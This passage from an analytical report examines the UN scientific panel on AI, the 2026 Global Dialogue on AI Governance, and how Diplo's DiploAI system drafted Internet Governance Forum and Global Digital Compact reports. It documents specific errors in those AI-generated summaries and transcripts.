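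Digital Watch reports one American objection, that the panel is an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and summarises statements by the panel's supporters, including Spain, China and the European Union. The Philippine outlet Inquirer Plus reported two more American objections. The US delegate said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members.

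Diplo had followed the selection rules through five drafts, and its report included the complaint about transparency. More than 2,600 people applied. Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had reviewed the candidates. The zero draft had named the same three bodies to support the panel's secretariat, but Rev.2 removed their names. CADE said this allowed "more flexible implementation". Guterres used that flexibility to give the three bodies a central part in the selection.

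Ukraine backed the panel but saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert whom Russia had nominated. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the maximum for any nationality, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The two Americans serve even though their government voted against the panel.

### The preliminary report and the panel's independence

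The panel released its preliminary report in New York on 1 July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, chair the panel. CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the report's central problem: governments need evidence to govern AI, but may act too late if they wait for it to be clear. The panel found that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. It also expected the benefits to go mainly to places that already have strong institutions, skills and data.

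CADE drew its comments from Bengio, Ressa, Guterres and Gill, who all speak for the panel or the UN. Gill went further, telling UN News (2026) that the unequal effects of AI are "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". CADE also states as fact that the panel's members are independent of governments, companies and institutions.

A week later, outside researchers disputed this point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has yet to show how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The resolution supports their concern. It requires members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts of interest, but does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Some members come from companies and governments, and outsiders cannot judge those ties from a general assurance of independence.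 None of this makes the panel's findings wrong, but CADE should have attributed the claim of independence to the UN.

### The Geneva dialogue

*Why Geneva’s AI week matters more than a single summit* (2026), an unsigned Digital Watch analysis published before the first dialogue, argues that the dialogue carries "far more weight than a ceremonial UN gathering". It also argues that the overlap with AI for Good and the annual WSIS Forum suggests that separate debates on AI are starting to merge. The evidence for this is mainly that the events were scheduled together. States had decided in the 2025 resolution to hold the dialogue beside AI for Good, and had also decided to move it to New York the following year. The article also suits the GIP's interest in promoting Geneva.

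Events in July gave the thesis little support. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) reports that participants criticised the fragmentation of AI forums and called for a "dialogue of dialogues". Four days before the dialogue opened, the ITU announced another body, the AI for Good Global Commission. DENIC also reports that the US government rejects the UN dialogue, which limits what the forum can achieve on a technology in which American companies lead.

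Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the dialogue's meeting on 6 and 7 July. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026) lists its four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, gaps between countries, safety and compatible rules, and human rights. The programme in Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) names Diplo's director, Kurbalija, as co-chair of the session on gaps between countries, alongside a minister from Trinidad and Tobago. Diplo was again covering a UN process in which its director took part, and neither the Digital Watch event page nor CADE's later report on the outcome mentions his role.

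That later report, CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL: Talk!, puts it at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. One figure may count registrations and the other attendance.

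The two accounts differ more on substance. CADE lists human rights among the recurring themes and speaks of "emerging areas of convergence". The lawyers at EJIL: Talk! read the statements that delegations submitted and found a split on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The lawyers thought access to AI technology was the most likely area for real commitments. Their method resembles Teleanu's close reading of the Compact drafts, and it shows, as CADE's short notice could not, that a subject can recur in a debate because states disagree about it.

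The Center on International Cooperation is more favourable in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). It values the dialogue because every country takes part on formally equal terms, which the G7 and the OECD cannot offer. But it thinks this breadth makes agreement harder, and that states will have to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Its praise is more credible than Digital Watch's because it came after the meeting and acknowledges this difficulty. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) also welcome the forum as a "rare opportunity" at a time when international cooperation is shrinking. The programme lists Aneja as a speaker in the session that Kurbalija co-chaired, so this is a participant's view.

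The co-chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September. In it, they acknowledge that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes this passage, but CADE's notice omits it. On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the second dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The panel has begun to publish thematic briefs and should finish its first full annual report in time for that meeting. The new co-chairs must also run the consultations on "common understandings" in time for the review of the Compact in September 2027, when states may decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue in their present form.

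## Reports from the Internet Governance Forum and the use of AI to write them

Diplo could compare a handful of drafts in the two UN negotiations, but the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) consists of hundreds of discussions and produces no negotiating drafts. Its 20th meeting, in Lillestrøm, Norway, in June 2025, had 262 sessions in five days, according to the draft summary the IGF (2025) issued on the last day. Nobody can attend more than a fraction of them. Diplo has reported on the forum for about a decade, at first with human rapporteurs and since 2023 with its own AI system.

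### From rapporteurs to DiploAI

Digital Watch's *IGF Report* (2015) covered that year's meeting in Brazil, with support from the Internet Society. For the next meeting, in Guadalajara, Mexico, Digital Watch's *IGF2016 Daily1* (2016) promised a report within hours of each session, a daily newsletter and a final thematic analysis. Digital Watch's *11th Internet Governance Forum* (2016) explains that the aim was to help people absorb what happened in many parallel sessions. The IGF later described the result as "detailed and immensely useful reporting from all sessions", of which there were more than 200.

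More than 30 rapporteurs contributed to the Geneva Internet Platform's *GIP WSIS Forum Report 2016* (2016), which covered a related UN meeting. For many of them, the work was also training to become curators of the Digital Watch observatory.

Diplo brought in DiploAI for the 2023 forum in Kyoto. The system combines several large language models, which Diplo has fine-tuned with material on digital governance. The first Kyoto newsletter, Digital Watch's *IGF 2023* (2023), announced a "hybrid system" in which AI would prepare reports on all the sessions and work alongside a human team. The final report, Digital Watch's *IGF 2023* (2023), counts 300 sessions, 1,240 speakers and 15 days of video at the forum.

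Diplo published AI-written session reports again from Riyadh in December 2024. Before the Lillestrøm meeting, Digital Watch's *Internet Governance Forum 2025* (2025) announced Diplo's formal partnership with the IGF Secretariat and the Norwegian government for the event. The IGF's draft summary claims that AI-generated reporting appeared at the forum "for the first time" in 2025. Such reporting had appeared there two years earlier, so the claim is wrong unless the Secretariat meant the first time it had offered such reports as its own service.

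### From recording to report

The IGF streams and transcribes every session. DiploAI works from the official transcript, or from the recording when a report is needed quickly. It generates a short summary, a list of main points and a longer report, and since 2024 Diplo has included the transcript below the report on some pages. Diplo then uses the same material in its other products, which Digital Watch's *IGF 2025 Highlights by DiploAI and experts* (2025) describes.

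| Output in 2025 | What it contains | Human check that Diplo describes |
|---|---|---|
| Session reports | Main points, speakers' views, agreements and disagreements | None |
| Daily summaries | Main issues and questions from the day's transcripts | Diplo's team produces them "with the support of DiploAI" |
| Knowledge graphs | Links between topics and speakers | None |
| Chatbot | Answers about speakers, arguments and transcripts | None |
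| Personalised updates | News on topics that each participant chose | "Expert-verified" |

Diplo claims expert verification only for the personalised updates. It does not say what the experts compared the updates with, or whether they listened to the recordings.

The Kyoto session reports begin with a disclaimer that Diplo cannot guarantee the accuracy or completeness of the reports or the chatbot's answers. Diplo put a similar warning on its AI-generated records of UN consultations in 2024, adding that it had left in any spelling mistakes. Its reports on the Compact sessions at Riyadh and Lillestrøm begin directly with the summary, so a reader who arrives from a search engine could easily take them for edited work.

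### Two sessions at Lillestrøm

On 25 June 2025 a panel discussed how to put the Compact into practice. The IGF (2025) published the organisers' plan, which listed an update on implementation. The moderator, Filippo Pierozzi, began with this update, which included the talks in New York on the scientific panel and the global dialogue. The day before, Costa Rica and Spain had issued Rev.3 of the resolution on the scientific panel and the dialogue.

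Digital Watch's *Open Forum #48 Implementation of the Global Digital Compact* (2025) includes this update in its transcript, but DiploAI left the talks out of both the summary and the full report. Diplo was tracking the same talks elsewhere on its website. A diplomat following the talks who read only the generated text would have had no reason to open the transcript.

The summary also contradicts the full report. It gives 38 percent as the share of Africans who are offline, while the full report gives it as the share who are online. Diplo's newsletter for the following day, Digital Watch's *IGF 2025* (2025), reports that more than half of Africans are offline, so the error is almost certainly in the summary, which is the part most people will read.

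DiploAI also overstated how far people agreed. It reported a "consensus" on information integrity among UN agencies, governments and humanitarian organisations. This seems to be based on three panellists, from UNESCO, the UN refugee agency and the Brazilian government.

The report is still useful because it records who argued what. Leanda Barrington Leach of the Five Rights Foundation credited civil society groups with strengthening the Compact's provisions on children, which had been weak in early drafts. Comparing the drafts would show the change but not who pressed for it. Jaqueline Trevisan Pigatto of Data Privacy Brazil asked about targets and metrics, most of which negotiators had removed the year before.

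The IGF (2025) published the organisers' own report on a session about internet access in wartime. The organisers describe blackouts and bans on repair missions in Gaza, attacks on phone towers and repair crews in Sudan, and sanctions that keep spare parts out of Syria. They also explain a legal difficulty: humanitarian law protects civilian objects but often treats telecoms networks as serving both civilian and military purposes.

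Diplo's newsletter covers the same session but names no countries. It reports the main finding, that armed conflict has become the leading cause of internet shutdowns, and the proposal for a joint mechanism to get repair equipment into affected areas. It also includes an idea missing from the organisers' report, for phones that can connect directly to each other in an emergency. Three country names would have added very little length, even to a newsletter that has to cover a whole day briefly.

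The newsletter attributes nearly everything to "participants", so readers cannot tell a minister's view from a campaigner's. It also gives the share of electronic waste that is recycled as 32 percent and the rest as 78 percent, which adds up to 110 percent. Diplo's team put its name to the newsletter, so human involvement did not catch every mistake.

Diplo and the organisers reported the same main point from a Riyadh session on carrying out the Compact. Both the organisers' report (IGF, 2024) and Digital Watch's *Open Forum #42 Global Digital Cooperation* (2024) make digital skills and literacy a top priority. Diplo's version also records Anriette Esterhuysen's argument for merging the Compact's follow-up with that of WSIS to spare countries extra work. However, it misnames Esterhuysen's organisation, the Association for Progressive Communications, as an "Alliance". The full report is headed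 "Revised Summary", apparently left over from an earlier step.

### AI records of the Compact talks

Diplo also used DiploAI to report on the Compact negotiations. Its Digital Watch record of the consultation on 29 February 2024 has a separate entry for each delegation. Bangladesh wanted digital sovereignty among the Compact's principles and noted that the section on commitments did not mention internet governance. Costa Rica wanted AI to remain central. The Swedish co-facilitator explained that the chapter on emerging technologies was only a placeholder while other UN discussions continued. A small mission that had missed the three-hour meeting could quickly look up these positions and later compare them with the drafts.

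The same record includes a framework that does not exist. Brazil's delegate mentioned the "PACT", presumably the Pact for the Future, and DiploAI expanded this into "Partnership Approach, Community-focused Transformation". Costa Rica's entry calls the Global Digital Compact the "Global Development Compact". Zambia's co-facilitator spoke for 13 minutes, but DiploAI's summary is one sentence about instructions for running the session.

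DiploAI also misread abbreviations at Kyoto. In Digital Watch's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023), it expanded IGF as "Inter-institutional facilitation" and GDC as "Global Development Community". It then presented Yuichiro Abe's criticism of the Compact process as criticism of leadership within this nonexistent community. The Compact reports from Riyadh and Lillestrøm do not repeat this error, which suggests the system improved, although two sessions are a small sample.

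Some mistakes are easy to spot. The transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), from 5 April 2024, has "Sierra draft" for "zero draft", and no delegate would be misled by that. But two others affect the meaning:

- The Group of 77 and China objected to conditions on technology transfer. In UN texts the usual condition is that transfers take place "on mutually agreed terms", but the transcript has "unmutually agreed terms", which is the opposite.
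- The co-facilitators' planned review of the Compact appears as "biannual", or twice a year. The zero draft provided for a review every two years. The speaker may have used the wrong word, but DiploAI did not flag the conflict with the draft.

The transcript is nevertheless more accurate than Diplo's timeline on one point. The Digital Watch page on the Compact dates the first reading of the zero draft to 5 April. According to the transcript, the co-facilitators presented the draft that day and scheduled the first reading for 12 April, and the Group of 77 and China asked for a later date.

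That timeline is also the one that names the wrong pair of countries as co-facilitators. Its entry on the ministerial meeting of September 2023 mentions "some discussions on a specific topic" without naming the topic. Anyone who read the whole page could have corrected the countries, so it seems that nobody at Diplo read it all before publication.

### The compacts that DiploAI wrote

In March 2024 Diplo also had DiploAI write its own versions of the Compact. Diplomats and others met in Geneva on 19 and 20 March for a dialogue on digital governance. DiploAI used the rapporteurs' notes, the participants' conversations with a Diplo chatbot and background documents to generate two texts of 1,043 and 2,706 words, dated 22 March. Digital Watch published them with a third compact, which 22 students had negotiated at a summer school in the Netherlands in August 2023, with some help from AI.

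The co-facilitators issued the real zero draft ten days after DiploAI's versions. Neither version included the draft's scientific panel or global dialogue. The AI section of the shorter version lists general aims, such as ethical principles, research, inclusion and "AI for social good". The closest match to the draft's proposals is the longer version's "global observatory for AI ethics and policy", but the text doesn't specify its members, tasks or reporting schedule. The longer version also mentions funding mechanisms for AI projects without giving an amount.

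The likely reason is that DiploAI kept close to the outline the co-facilitators had published in February. Both of its texts use the outline's four areas for action, with nearly the same headings, and open in a very similar way to it. The co-facilitators then added a fifth objective, on the digital economy, which DiploAI also missed. The outline's chapter on AI was the placeholder Sweden's ambassador had described, so DiploAI had little to develop.

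DiploAI was more specific elsewhere than in its list of AI aims. The longer version calls for language models in local languages and for ways to audit algorithms and compensate people they harm. But much of its extra length is repetition. For example, two principles about respect for local cultures share a long run of identical words. Neither version has a numerical target apart from the year 2030, though the students proposed some, including 10 percent of development aid for digital projects.

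Diplo called the method experimental and did not present the texts as forecasts. The texts are adequate summaries of what was already under discussion, but a negotiator preparing for April would have learned little from them about the proposals that states argued over for the next 17 months.

### What AI adds to the reporting

eTrade for all's *Will AI take over diplomatic reporting* summarises a 2023 online debate in which Diplo set out its argument for AI reporting. Software that records, transcribes and summarises meetings could save small missions and organisations a lot of time. Diplomats would still have to check for mistranslations, double meanings and the implications of particular phrases. One speaker, Ambassador Bhatia, warned that AI-written texts can "mimic authority without any substance".

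Using AI to write reports saves time, but the missions with the fewest staff are also the least able to check the results. For example, a transcript in the Compact records reversed the usual wording on technology transfer, and a delegate would need to know that wording to notice the error.

Diplo had already promised reports within hours in 2016, when human rapporteurs covered all the sessions, so speed is a weaker argument for AI than it looks. AI adds a searchable transcript and a chatbot, and it makes each report much less work, which lets Diplo cover more events. Diplo's Digital Watch page *Just-in-time reporting with a human-AI edge* lists 50 session reports from the World Economic Forum's January 2026 meeting in Davos alone. However, rapporteurs get no training when software writes the reports.

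Diplo has since made some of its reports easier to check. In Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management*, a session report from 2026, statements in the summary have numbers that appear to refer to passages in the transcript. Such references would have let a reader quickly settle the question of the 38 percent, but they do not help a reader find points that the summary omits.

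### A permanent forum and the 2026 meeting

Diplo was the official reporting partner of the IGF at Lillestrøm, when the forum's future was in doubt. Its ten-year mandate was due for review in the WSIS+20 talks, and Norway, the host and Diplo's other partner, openly supported renewal. Diplo's newsletter for 26 June covers the debate fairly, reporting strong support for the forum but also the complaint that it tries to "please everyone" and so cannot go into any subject deeply. The team's introduction is less reliable in claiming that there was "no enthusiasm for new bodies and forums" at the UN, since states created both the scientific panel and the global dialogue two months later.

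States made the IGF permanent in late 2025 through General Assembly resolution 80/173, as HapaKenya's *Kenya to reclaim global stage host of 2026 Internet Governance Forum* (2026) reports. The forum no longer depends on periodic renewal. An expert group met in New York in April 2026 to discuss reforms, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026). The forum's advisory group held consultations in Nairobi in June.

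The first IGF since that decision will also be held in Nairobi, from 14 to 18 December 2026, and the IGF (2026) expects more than 250 sessions. As of 5 December, Diplo does not appear to have announced how it will report on them.
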